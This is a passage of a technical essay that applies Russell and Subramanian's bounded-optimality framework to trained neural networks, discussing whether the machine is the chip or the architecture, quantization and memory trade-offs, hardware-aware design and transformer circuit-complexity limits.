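# What counts as the machine and what as the program when a neural network is trained

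## What do "machine" and "program" mean in bounded optimality?

Bounded optimality is a standard of rational behaviour for agents with limited computing power. An agent meets it when its program achieves at least as much expected utility, over a stated set of environments, as any other program that could run on the same machine. The phrase was already in use in artificial intelligence research in the late 1980s, and *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defined it precisely. Applying the definition requires first specifying a fixed machine and the set of programs to compare on it. Both are easy to identify for a chess program on a personal computer, but harder for a trained neural network, which can be treated either as a program that runs on a chip or as a machine whose program is a long list of numbers.

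Russell and Subramanian were reacting to older standards of rationality that real agents either could not meet or could meet without behaving sensibly. A perfectly rational agent acts at every instant to maximise expected utility, given what it has perceived. Choosing takes computing time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. A weaker standard, calculative rationality, requires only that the agent eventually return the choice that was right when it began to deliberate. A chess program that meets this standard finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. Metalevel rationality requires the best combination of computing and acting at each decision, but finding that combination is itself a computation, often a harder one than the original problem.

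Bounded optimality optimises over programs because programs are what a designer controls. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that, for a bounded system, the question of which action is rational has no answer when the system cannot compute it. One can still ask which configuration of the system would do best on average.

### The definitions of 1995

The formal account starts outside the agent. At each instant t = 0, 1, 2, … the agent receives a percept from a set O and performs an action from a set A. An agent function is a mapping

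f: O^t → A

where O^t is the whole sequence of percepts up to time t. It amounts to an enormous table with one row for every possible history and one action in each row. The table contains nothing about how the agent arrives at the action. Doing nothing is also an action, so an agent that is still thinking at time t has a null action in that row, and slow thinking therefore shows up as behaviour.

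An environment consists of a set of states with a starting state, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and a filter that determines what the agent perceives of each state. Russell and Subramanian assume environments are discrete and deterministic to simplify the notation, and say that none of their results depends significantly on these assumptions.

Inside the agent they put a machine and a program. The machine M is a fixed interpreter:

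M: L_M × I × O → I × A

Here L_M is the set of all programs that M can run, and I is the set of internal states, roughly the possible contents of working memory. L_M is finite because only finitely many programs are short enough to fit in M's finite memory. In one time step the machine takes the program, the current internal state and the newest percept, and returns a new internal state and an action. The program stays the same from step to step. The machine can execute only a finite number of instructions per step. A program that needs more than one step stores its partial results in the internal state, and the machine emits the null action or repeats its last action until the program finishes.

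Agent(l, M) is the agent function that a program l implements when it runs on a machine M. It depends on both the program and the machine. On a faster machine, the same program may finish before the next percept arrives instead of after it, in which case it implements a different agent function. After a long deliberation, the action that follows a percept may reflect something the agent perceived many steps earlier rather than that percept.

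Collecting the behaviours that M can produce under one program or another gives the feasible set:

Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L_M }

Feasibility is a stricter condition than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually returns the right output, but it is feasible on M only if some program in L_M returns the right output at the right time.

A utility function U then assigns a number to each complete history of the environment. It belongs to the designer, who uses it to state the problem, and the program need not contain any representation of it. The value of a program is the utility of the history that results from running it:

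V(l, M, E) = U(effects(Agent(l, M), E))

where "effects" stands for the sequence of states that the agent function brings about in environment E. If the designer has several environments in mind, with a probability for each, the value is the probability-weighted average, and E can stand for the whole weighted set. The definition of a bounded-optimal program is now one line:

l_opt = argmax of V(l, M, E) over all l in L_M

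"Argmax" means the program with the highest value. If several programs tie, they all qualify. There is always at least one, because the number of programs is finite.

### The chess computer

Perfect rationality looks almost the same in this notation:

f_opt = argmax of V(f, E) over all agent functions f

What has gone is M. The maximum runs over every possible table of behaviour, including tables that no available computer could produce in time.

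Russell and Subramanian illustrate the difference with chess. The environment is a set of games under tournament rules against some population of human grandmasters, and M is a standard personal computer. The function f_opt then describes an agent whose moves collect the highest possible expected number of points against those opponents. They claim that no program can make M play this way, which in the notation above means that f_opt is not in Feasible(M). For example, one can write a program that carries alpha-beta search to the end of the game, working through the possible continuations and skipping those that cannot affect the choice. Its choice in each position would be the best move against perfect play, but on a real computer its clock would run out before it finished searching. The agent function it implements therefore has null actions where f_opt has moves, and the program loses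 on time.

A bounded-optimal program for the same computer does exist. Suppose the program memory is 8 megabytes, or 2^26 bits. It can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number more than twenty million digits long. Far fewer of them play legal chess. At least one of these has the best expected score under tournament conditions, and any program with that score is an l_opt. Russell and Subramanian do not identify one. Their definition guarantees that an optimum exists but gives no procedure for finding or recognising it. They could exhibit provably optimal programs only for much simpler machines, such as a simulated mail sorter working against deadlines.

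For any program l on M the three values stand in a fixed order:

V(l, M, E) ≤ V(l_opt, M, E) ≤ V(f_opt, E)

The gap on the right exists because the machine is limited, so no programmer can close it, but a better program can close the gap on the left. Changing what counts as the machine moves the boundary between the two gaps.

### A machine with four programs

A small example shows how that boundary moves. A machine receives a 0 or a 1 at each step and must answer with a 0 or a 1. Its program memory holds two bits, the answer to a 0 followed by the answer to a 1, and it has no working memory. L_M then contains four programs: 00 always answers 0, 11 always answers 1, 01 copies the percept, and 10 inverts it.

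Suppose each percept is 1 with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and utility is the fraction of steps after the first on which the answer matches the previous percept. A perfectly rational agent would repeat the previous percept and score 1. No program on this machine can do that, because the machine retains nothing from one step to the next. Always answering 1 has an expected score of 0.9. Copying the current percept scores 0.82 (0.9² + 0.1²), inverting it scores 0.18, and always answering 0 scores 0.1. The bounded-optimal program is therefore 11, which answers 1 whatever the percept.

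We can add a third program bit to the machine, along with a cell that stores the previous percept. The machine works as before when this bit is 0 and outputs the contents of the cell when it is 1. Of the eight possible programs, four behave as the old ones did and four score 1. The program that always answers 1 still behaves the same way and scores 0.9 on the same environments, but it is no longer optimal because other programs now score higher.

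### Neural networks and training

A neural network is a function assembled from many small arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds up the products together with one more adjustable number, and applies a fixed operation to the sum, very often one that replaces negative results with zero. The adjustable numbers are the weights, also called parameters. The units stand in layers, and each layer takes as input the outputs of the layer before. For a network with one layer between input and output, the whole calculation is

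y = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where x is the input, y is the output, and W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ contain the weights. With three inputs, four units in the middle and two outputs, there are 26 of them. One run of the calculation from input to output is a forward pass.

The network architecture is everything about such a formula that is fixed before the weights have values: the number and width of its layers, which units connect to which, and what operations they perform. In their 1995 paper, Russell and Subramanian instead use "architecture" for M, which is whatever runs the program. A reader who assumes the modern sense will think they answered a question that they did not discuss. From here on, M is therefore called "the machine", and "architecture" refers only to the layout of a network.

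A language model is a network that continues text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). Most current language models are transformers, a family of network architectures in which an operation called attention lets the calculation at each token use the tokens before it. One forward pass gives a probability for every possible next token. Ordinary software around the network then picks one, appends it to the text and starts another pass. A chain of thought is intermediate text that the model produces this way before its answer. Later passes take this text as input, so it can hold partial results, much as working memory does in the definition of M.

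A network's weights usually get their values through training. The weights start at more or less arbitrary values, and a score called the loss measures how far the network's outputs on a set of examples are from the desired ones. An algorithm called gradient descent calculates the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, moves all the weights slightly that way, and repeats this many times before returning one setting of the weights. The architecture usually stays fixed throughout, so training is a search through the possible settings of one network's weights. In general, this search is not guaranteed to find the best setting.

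Whether a program is bounded-optimal does not depend on how it was found, because the definition compares programs only by what they do on the machine. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026), for example, a language model wrote out every weight of small game-playing networks from the rules of the games alone, without any gradient descent. With the same weights, a feed-forward network (one without loops) of the kind in the formula above computes the same function whatever procedure produced them.

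In their section on learning, Russell and Subramanian likewise keep the learning algorithm outside the agent. They prove that, with high probability, a learned program falls short of l_opt by no more than a small stated amount. They first specify a finite language of decision rules for the learner to choose from, and they compare the learned program only with programs built from those rules. Because the language is fixed in advance, l_opt is clearly defined as the best of these programs.

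### Which programs are the rivals?

People who train a network and then ask whether it is optimal don't specify the language L_M. The network fits the formula M: L_M × I × O → I × A in more than one way.

One can take M to be the network architecture together with whatever carries out a forward pass. The program l is then the setting of the weights, the percept is the input, the action is the output, and L_M contains every possible setting of the weights, which is the set that training searches. One can also take M to be the chip. The program is then all the code and data in the chip's memory, including the weights, and L_M also contains networks with other architectures and programs that contain no network. An intermediate option is a machine that runs any network up to a certain size. With any of these machines, one must also choose whether M has to answer after a single forward pass or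 may run many.

The 1995 paper offers limited guidance. It treats neural networks as part of the program. In its mail-sorting example, whole networks with different running times are candidates for inclusion. That would favour the broader readings, but the example was a convenient model of one application, and the definitions work with any M for which someone can specify L_M.

Cognitive scientists have used this freedom openly. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, adopted the definition to explain human behaviour as the output of the best program for a limited mind. In their model of a person trying to detect a faint signal, the machine compares a noisy input with a threshold and answers yes or no, and the program space is the set of possible thresholds. In a general model of the mind, the program space is every program that can be written in a language of if-then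 rules. They also allow a theorist to posit a comprehensive machine and then admit only programs that represent strategies of interest. The same person can be modelled in each of these ways, so the theorist chooses which alternatives the person's behaviour is compared with.

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) directly compares three program spaces for one set of games. A prompted writer supplies game-playing networks without training, and the experimenters vary what the writer may change. In one condition, the layout is fixed and only the weights are free. In another, the writer designs the layout in a small language of network operations and supplies all the weights. In the third, it writes ordinary numerical code under the same loop rules and caps, but with additional operations such as division and comparison. The experimenters specified the language for free layouts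 only after they knew the results for the fixed one, so they call those analyses exploratory.

The caps in that experiment also show how hard it is to change the program space without changing anything else. A free design may use up to 1.5 billion multiply-and-add operations per step, close to the fixed network's 1.33 billion, but it may have up to 150,000 parameters, 2.6 times as many as the fixed network. The running times do not match either. The two settings could therefore count as nearly the same machine if a machine is defined by its amount of arithmetic, but not if it is defined by its amount of memory.

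The distinction between weights and code is not sharp either, because a network that runs in a loop can store an arbitrary program in its weights and execute it. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows this by construction.

Whether a trained network is bounded-optimal depends on which programs L_M contains, so a claim that it is bounded-optimal is incomplete unless it specifies L_M. If L_M grows and every old program still behaves as it did, the best attainable value cannot fall, because the old optimum is still available. But the old optimum is no longer optimal if any added program has a higher value. This reasoning does not apply if the new machine also changes how the old programs behave, as a chip that ran the network more slowly would. Removing programs from L_M can make a mediocre program optimal, and if only one program is left, it is bounded-optimal however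 badly it performs.

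## What is optimal if the machine is the hardware?

If M is a chip, the program l includes the network, the code that runs it, and the number format, which determines how many bits each weight occupies. Two programs that contain the same network and give identical answers can still differ in value because one answers sooner.

*Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) shows that storing a network's weights differently can make it faster without changing the function it computes. A ternary network has only −1, 0 and +1 as weights. Existing layouts use two bits for every weight, or 1.625 if they pack five weights into a byte. The new layout uses one bit to record whether a weight is zero and a second bit for its sign only if it isn't, so a network with a fraction z of zeros takes 2 − z bits per weight. A chip that serves few requests at once spends most of its time fetching weights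 from memory. Because the new layout leaves fewer bits to fetch, the network produced text up to 1.15 times as fast on a 24-core processor and up to 1.27 times as fast on a separate graphics chip. If time matters at all, a program with the old layout is not optimal on either chip.

### Deadlines and time costs

Russell and Subramanian worked out what is optimal on a very simple machine of this kind. Its task is divided into separate episodes, each ending when the agent acts. Its programs are sequences of decision procedures, and each procedure i has a run time t_i and a quality q_i. The quality is the expected utility of taking the procedure's recommended action at the start of the episode. The machine runs the procedures in order on the same input. When it has to act, it follows the recommendation of the highest-quality procedure it has completed.

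A neural network is one such procedure. Russell and Subramanian write t_M for the longest run time of any procedure that M can accommodate. In their example of feed-forward networks whose run time is proportional to their size, t_M is the run time of the largest network that fits in the machine's memory.

Suppose the agent must act by a known deadline t_d, and acting earlier brings no benefit. The value of a sequence is then the highest quality among the procedures it completes in time. Running anything before the best of these only uses up time, so a single procedure is enough. This is their Theorem 1:

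r* = argmax of q_i over all procedures with t_i ≤ t_d

Suppose instead that there is no deadline but each unit of time costs c. A sequence is worth its highest quality minus c times its total run time. Every procedure except the best adds to the cost and contributes nothing, so again one procedure is enough. Theorem 2 identifies it:

r* = argmax of (q_i − c·t_i) over all procedures

The proofs are short and show how the optimum depends on the chip. Suppose networks take t = 1, 2, 3, … seconds to run on one chip and have quality 1 − e^(−0.9t), and a network's value is its quality minus 0.01 for each second of run time. The five-second network is optimal, with a value of 0.989 − 0.05 = 0.939. On a chip twice as fast, it takes 2.5 seconds and its value is 0.964, but the six-second network now takes three seconds and has a value of 0.965. The five-second network is therefore no longer optimal,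 although its weights have not changed. With a three-second deadline, switching to the faster chip changes the optimum from the three-second network to the six-second one.

### The mail sorter

A single network is no longer enough when the agent doesn't know how long it has. Russell and Subramanian give three procedures with qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and run times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds. Running only the best procedure gives an expected quality of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because the deadline comes first 70% of the time. Running the quickest and then the middle one gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. No sequence does better, though the middle procedure alone does equally well.

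Their larger example is a simulated mail sorter, based on a real system that used a single network on a chip. The machine scans the address on a letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. It scores 1 for the right bin and 0 for the wrong one. It can also reject a letter, which takes no time. The next letter's arrival signals the machine to act on its best recommendation so far, so it never jams.

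The program could draw on 40 networks with evenly spaced run times from 1 to 40. A network that ran for time t had accuracy 1 − e^(−λt), with λ = 0.9. Letters arrived at random intervals, and the experimenters varied the mean interval. For each mean, they computed the best sequence of networks and compared it with three simpler programs: the best single network, a network whose run time equalled the mean interval, and a network whose run time let it finish in 90% of cases. Each of these three programs could also fall back on rejecting the letter.

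The best sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute, where the sequence was about 7% ahead on the same hardware. At that rate and slower ones, the sequence led because it rejected fewer letters, since a quick network had usually produced an answer before a slower one was interrupted. Another test varied the spread of intervals between letters while keeping the mean at 20 seconds. As arrivals became less regular, the sequence's performance barely fell and its lead over the best single network grew.

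The 7% depends on an accuracy curve that Russell and Subramanian assumed and did not measure. The more instructive result is that the optimal program on this machine can be a schedule of several networks, which someone comparing trained networks one at a time would never find.

### More weights or more precise weights?

On current chips, limited memory requires a choice that did not arise with the mail sorter. Fourteen gigabytes is 112 billion bits, enough for 7 billion weights at 16 bits each or 28 billion at 4 bits. The two networks have different architectures, but both fit, so if the chip is the machine, both are candidates for the optimal program.

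Quantization stores weights in few bits by rounding each one to the nearest of a small set of permitted values. The formats usually also store a scaling number for each block of weights. A 16-bit scaling number for every 64 weights adds a quarter of a bit per weight, so "4-bit" weights take 4.25 bits each and 14 GB holds about 26 billion of them. According to *LiftQuant* (2026), GPT-oss-120B and Kimi-K2, two large models with public weights, have a native format of about 4.25 bits per weight.

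A formula from *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) puts size and precision on one scale. N weights of P bits each are worth as much as

N_eff = N · (1 − e^(−P/γ))

weights of full precision, where γ is a constant fitted to experiments. Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, combined this with a memory limit. If the memory holds B bits, then N = B/P, and the best precision is the one that maximises (1 − e^(−P/γ))/P. With their fitted γ of 3.32, 14 GB is worth about 7 billion full-precision weights at 16 bits per weight, 19 billion at 4.25 bits and 28 billion at 1.25 bits.

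Much of this apparently strong evidence for very low precision comes from the choice of formula. The expression (1 − e^(−P/γ))/P falls as P rises for every positive γ. Anyone who fits this curve and then holds memory fixed will conclude that fewer bits are better, whatever the data, so the comparison has to be based on trained models instead.

Maskey and colleagues trained three models, each with about 7.8 GB of weights, on 150 billion tokens with equivalent recipes. When training the two low-precision models, they computed outputs with rounded weights and applied the updates to an unrounded copy.

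| | 4 billion weights, 16-bit | 12 billion weights, 4-bit | 31 billion weights, 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions), % | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), % | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| MBPP (short Python programs), % | 19.0 | 26.4 | 30.0 |
| Tokens per second, one user | 88.8 | 79.3 | 60.7 |

The 1-bit and 4-bit models both beat the 16-bit model on all twelve benchmarks in the study. The 1-bit model came first on nine, and the 4-bit model on the other three.

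Other studies found different optima. In *ParetoQ* (2025), weights of 1.58, 2 and 3 bits generally did better than 4-bit weights for the same memory, and 1-bit weights did worst. *QuEST* (2025), which lowers the precision of intermediate results as well as weights, found 4 bits slightly better than 3 and better than anything higher. These studies use different number formats. Maskey and colleagues let the permitted values adapt to the weights, while most earlier work spaced them evenly. They suspect that formats and narrow tests explain much of the disagreement in this literature.

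Which network is optimal on a given chip can also depend on the task, as one would expect from a definition that includes the environments. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights in about 1,700 configurations, rounding the weights of finished models without retraining them. 4-bit weights were generally the best use of memory on science questions, but not on competition mathematics. There, the 8-billion-weight model at 8 bits (8.9 GB) consistently beat the 14-billion-weight model at 4 bits (9.3 GB), and the 14-billion-weight model at 8 bits (15.5 GB) beat the 32-billion-weight model at 4 bits (18 GB).

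Memory must also hold a language model's KV cache, which stores results of the attention calculation for every token so far and grows with the text. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a 4-billion-weight model occupies 2.5 GB at 4 bits but needs another 4.4 GB to write 32,000 tokens. In their mathematics tests, models with less than about 4.2 GB of weights gained more from using extra memory for weights, while larger ones gained more from using it to write longer text. The cache's precision is a separate choice. In development tests for *Spend Bytes on Breadth* (2026), the best setting rose from 2 bits to 8 as the memory allowed for the cache grew eightfold, and on the final tests it varied with the model.

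These choices interact, so we cannot settle them separately. In *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict*, Veldanda (2026) trained 98 tiny language models of about 60,000 weights each. Transformers of equal size differed by up to 22.6% in loss depending only on their depth and width, and the ranking of shapes reversed with the amount of training data. Switching to ternary weights raised the loss by 5.3% for the best transformer and by 28.1% for another type of network, although the transformers kept 11–22% of their weights at full precision, which makes their result look better. At this scale, a comparison of number formats that uses one fixed shape may mostly measure the effect of the shape.

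The analysis so far leaves out the last row of the table. The models that score higher are slower. If all three give answers of 200 tokens, the 16-bit model needs about 2.3 seconds, the 4-bit model about 2.5 and the 1-bit model about 3.3. By Theorem 1, the 1-bit model is therefore the best of the three on the Python tasks with a deadline of four seconds, and the 4-bit model is the best with a deadline of three. With 2.4 seconds, only the 16-bit model finishes. By Theorem 2, the 4-bit model is also better than the 1-bit model once the penalty per second exceeds about 0.047 of the value of a solved task.

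These speeds are for one user. When a chip serves many users together, it fetches each weight once and applies it to all the requests, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Maskey and colleagues found that low precision no longer gave a speed-up at 256 simultaneous requests. The 31-billion-weight model does nearly eight times as much arithmetic per token as the 4-billion one, so it should fall much further behind on a busy server than in the table.

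### Designing a network for a chip

In *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) search for language model architectures to run on the NVIDIA Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. They minimise predicted loss subject to limits on response time and memory. This is close to Theorem 1, with loss in place of utility and thousands of designs in place of 40 networks.

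Their estimate of time rests on the fact that a chip can calculate and fetch data at the same time, so the slower activity sets the pace:

time = max(operations ÷ peak calculating speed, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

They evaluated 1,942 architectures on the Orin, trained 170 on 10 billion tokens each, and fitted a formula that predicts loss from depth, width and other features of the layout. They then picked a design that ran as fast on the Orin as Qwen2.5-0.5B, an existing small model, and trained both on the same data. On a standard text collection the new design had a perplexity of 50.9 against 63.1, or 19.4% lower. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

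The optimal designs depended on which limit was tight. All were mixtures of experts, networks whose layers contain several alternative blocks and send each token through only a few of them. While the model generates text for one user, the unused blocks take up memory but almost no time. If only generation time is limited, the best design has as many blocks as possible. If memory is limited, the best number is smaller, because each extra block displaces something else. Reading a long input also favours fewer blocks than writing a long output does. Sun and colleagues conclude that no architecture is best across platforms or uses. Their measurements come from the Orin, so for other platforms the conclusion is based mainly on the time formula.

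Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*, found that networks with equal numbers of weights and layers can differ greatly in speed. Wider layers with fewer attention units made generation faster, partly because they shrink the KV cache, but past a certain width accuracy fell. After training more than 200 models, they found designs that generated up to 42% more tokens per second than LLaMA-3.2 models on NVIDIA A100 chips, with up to 2.1% higher accuracy for the same training budget. They also note that Qwen2.5-1.5B runs faster than Qwen3-0.6B, which has the same number of layers and far fewer weights. Russell and Subramanian used proportionality between size and run time as an illustration, but it does not hold for these models.

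The preferred design can also depend on how much the model will be used. Bian and colleagues describe an earlier proposal to minimise the total arithmetic of training and use, and object that it requires a forecast of how many tokens the model will ever produce. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) works out what model to train for a given budget of repeated attempts at each problem. It consistently recommends smaller models, trained on much more data than the usual recipe prescribes. Bounded optimality supports only part of this reasoning, because time spent answering affects V(l, M, E) but the computation used in training does not. A program is still in L_M even if finding it would take more computation than anyone has.

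### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She gives examples from early computer science of good ideas that looked like failures on the machines of their day, and warns that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to try anything else. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this warning to transformers, arguing that because engineers optimise chips for them, other designs, such as text diffusion models, could be left without efficient hardware even if they would be better in the long run.

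If the machine is the chip, an idea that wins the hardware lottery may well deserve to win. An idea that suits the chip gives a better program on that chip, and bounded optimality includes no other kind of merit. Hooker objects to the choice of chips. Expressing that objection in terms of bounded optimality requires comparing the best program on one machine with the best program on another, but the definition holds the machine, M, fixed.

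### When can one ignore the chip?

Russell and Subramanian themselves thought strict bounded optimality too sensitive to details of the machine. Computer scientists had met the same problem with running times, and they dealt with it by ignoring constant factors: a sorting method whose time grows as n log n counts as better than one whose time grows as n², whichever computer runs it. Asymptotic bounded optimality carries this tolerance over to agents. Write kM for the machine M made k times faster, or given k times as much memory. In the average-case version (Definition 14), a program l qualifies on M if there is some number k such that, for every rival l′,

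V(l, kM, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E)

The worst-case version (Definition 13) sorts environments by a measure of complexity n. V*(l, M, n) is the lowest value that l obtains in any environment of complexity n, and l qualifies if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival l′ and every n > n₀,

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

Russell and Subramanian prove that this kind of optimality is the same as having the best possible growth in running time for ordinary computing problems, where a correct answer is worth more the sooner it comes and a wrong one is worth nothing (Theorem 8). They apply k to the machine rather than to the time allowed because their programs decide for themselves when to stop, so "let it run k times longer" has no clear meaning.

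In the earlier example of three procedures and an unknown deadline, this tolerance lets a universal program qualify, one written without knowing anything about the deadline. The program runs the best procedure for a one-second limit, then for two seconds, four, eight, and so on. This wastes time on M. But on a machine four times as fast, the program has an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The optimal sequence on M reaches 0.2 after two seconds and never exceeds 0.5. The universal program is at least as good at every moment, so it qualifies with k = 4.

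Trained networks gain less from k. Suppose the three models in the table are the only rivals and the Python tasks are the environment. The 1-bit model qualifies with k = 1.5, because on a chip that much faster it writes as quickly as the 16-bit model does now, and it solves more tasks than either rival. If the deadline leaves time for all three models, the 16-bit model does not qualify for any k, because a faster chip lets it finish sooner but it still solves 19% of the tasks. A high penalty on time could make the 16-bit model qualify, since finishing sooner would then have value in itself. Extra memory would help only by making room for longer text, because the number of weights is part of the program.

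So k allows for differences in speed but not in accuracy. The chip can be ignored if the chips differ only in speed, by a limited factor, and the network matches the best accuracy any rival can reach. The choice between a small precise network and a large imprecise one usually fails the second condition. A fixed k is also not enough if the required factor keeps growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, by the computation each needed in training to reach a given loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much at a loose target and 29 times as much at a stricter one. In contrast, the advantage of the training algorithm Adam over another, SGD, did not seem to change with scale. These figures concern training, not response time, but if response times behaved the same way, no single k would cover the difference between LSTMs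 and transformers.

Definition 13 may also fail to distinguish between programs on a real chip, because the chip's memory is finite. Beyond some level of complexity every program may fail equally, and then every program satisfies the definition. Russell and Subramanian hoped that good designs would stay good over a fair range of machines, provided the machines are neither so small that a slight change in size alters the best design nor so powerful that they can compute perfect decisions. They call this speculation. The results on precision and layout suggest that today's chips are often too small in this sense.

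### What training leaves out

Even when the chip is fixed, training explores very little of L_M. Engineers choose the architecture, the number format and the code, and gradient descent adjusts only the weights. A chip with 24 GB of memory holds 192 billion bits, and 7 billion 16-bit weights take up 112 billion of them. All possible settings of those weights make up one part in 2^(80 billion) of the memory's possible contents, and gradient descent follows one path through them. Searches like that of Sun and colleagues also vary a few design variables.

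A contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy illustrates what this can miss. Papailiopoulos, who runs it, began by asking two AI coding tools to train such a network. One returned a network with 6,080 weights and the other returned one with 1,644. Zarechnev (2026), in *57 Parameters Is All You Need*, later trained one with 57. The contest has a separate category for weights set by hand, which shows what a network can do whether or not training would find it. There *TinyAdder* claims nine weights, though its author admits to stretching the rules by counting a number once however often it recurs. If the chip is the machine, however, a program that uses an ordinary processor's built-in instruction for adding whole numbers beats all of these networks. It is exact, tiny and faster than any of them, so none of the networks is bounded-optimal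 on such a processor if speed matters at all.

The chip that trains a network is often not the chip that runs it. The 1-bit model of Maskey and colleagues fits easily on the graphics chip they used for speed tests, but the same network at 16 bits ran out of memory there. Training needs the unrounded weights, so a developer with only that chip could run the model but could not have trained it this way. V(l, M, E) depends on the chip that runs the program, so when people download a model to phones, laptops and servers, optimality is a separate question for each kind of device. Sun and colleagues note that architectures designed for data-centre chips often cannot meet the limits of small devices.

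## What is optimal if the machine is the network architecture running one forward pass?

Suppose the machine is the code for one forward pass, with the number format fixed and the weights unspecified. A program is then a choice of values for the weights, so with N weights of 16 bits each, L_M contains 2^(16N) programs. No state carries over from one input to the next.

In a dense network, where every weight takes part in every pass, all these programs take equally long. The small network described earlier, with three inputs, four units in the middle and two outputs, performs 12 multiplications and then another 8, whatever its 26 weights are. If all the weights in W₂ are zero, the output is always b₂, but the machine still performs all 20 multiplications. If the machine were the chip, a programmer could replace this network with code that returns b₂ without multiplying anything, but that code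 is not in L_M when the machine is the architecture.

Equal run times make Russell and Subramanian's theorems much simpler. If every weight setting takes time t, Theorem 2 becomes

argmax of (q_i − c·t) = argmax of q_i

because c·t is the same for every i and cannot affect the ranking. With a known deadline, either every setting finishes in time or none does. With an unknown deadline, each setting's expected quality is q_i multiplied by the probability that the deadline comes after t, which is also the same for all. In each case the optimum is the weight setting of highest quality. A faster chip does not change it, although in the earlier example a faster chip was enough to make the six-second network better than the five-second one.

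The chip can still matter if the world changes during the pass. A network that steers a vehicle acts on what its camera recorded t seconds ago, so it has to predict further ahead when the delay is half a second than when it is a tenth of a second. The delay is the same for every setting of the weights, but which setting has the highest quality depends on how long the delay is.

Asymptotic bounded optimality offers little leeway on this machine. A machine k times as fast returns the same answers in t/k. If q* is the highest quality of any weight setting, a setting of quality q qualifies only if

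q* − q ≤ c·t·(1 − 1/k)

With a pass of 0.1 seconds and a cost of 0.01 per second, the right-hand side stays below 0.001 however large k is.

### When the weights affect the run time

In some architectures, the run time depends on the weights. An early-exit network returns its answer from an intermediate layer as soon as the answer passes a confidence test. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* describes a 12-layer transformer with about 200 million weights, in which each layer repeats its calculation until a learned rule stops it. With a limit of three repetitions, a pass can take 12 to 36 layer calculations. This network scored 22% higher on mathematics than the same network without repetition, and 6.4% higher than a 36-layer network that used as much computation. Its performance on everyday knowledge barely improved. On such a machine, c·t depends on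 the weights, so a weight setting that stops early can be optimal even if its answers are slightly worse.

Mixtures of experts are a milder exception. If every token goes through eight of 64 blocks, the amount of arithmetic per token doesn't depend on the weights. But the weights determine which blocks each token goes through, and a chip that processes many tokens together must fetch more data when they go through different blocks.

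### Threshold circuits

Because every program runs for the same time, every program also takes the same number of consecutive steps. If a task needs more steps, no weight setting performs it perfectly, and the optimum is the best approximation. Complexity theory describes such limits with circuits.

A circuit is an arrangement of logic gates without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. A circuit has a fixed number of input bits, so a problem with inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and outputs 1 if at least k of them are 1 or, in the other version, if at most k are. AND, OR and NOT are special cases. TC⁰ is the class of yes/no problems solvable by a family of threshold circuits whose depth stays constant as n grows and whose size grows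 no faster than a fixed power of n.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer can compute only functions in TC⁰ in a single forward pass. They assume that the number of layers is fixed and that every intermediate value has at most c·log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens and c is a constant. A value of that size can specify a position in the input but cannot hold the whole input. Real networks use a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32, which is a tighter restriction once n is large. The limit on precision matters because earlier theorists had shown that transformers with unlimited precision can carry out any computation.

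The proof builds a circuit layer by layer. A value of c·log n bits can take only n^c different forms, so a circuit of acceptable size can contain a complete table for any operation on such values and look up the result in three levels of gates. A transformer layer needs three of these look-ups: one compares tokens, another weights them by the result, and another combines the outcome with the layer's input. It also needs two sums over all the tokens. A threshold circuit can add n such numbers, to the required precision, in some constant depth s. Each layer therefore takes 9 + 2s levels. A transformer with d layers, including three levels to read the input, takes

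3 + (9 + 2s)·d

levels, and n does not appear. The weights do not appear either. The limit applies to every function in Feasible(M), so better training cannot get around it. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* gives a related result for families of transformers: *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) shows that TC⁰ circuits can still do the work when there is a separate network for each input length, with a vocabulary that grows as n².

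Proving that a particular problem lies outside TC⁰ is much harder, so the best-known limits on transformers depend on unproven conjectures. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) studies how a student's mastery of basic concepts affects the concepts that build on them. It separates what it proves unconditionally from what remains open for general threshold circuits, and therefore for transformers.

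### Composing permutations of five objects

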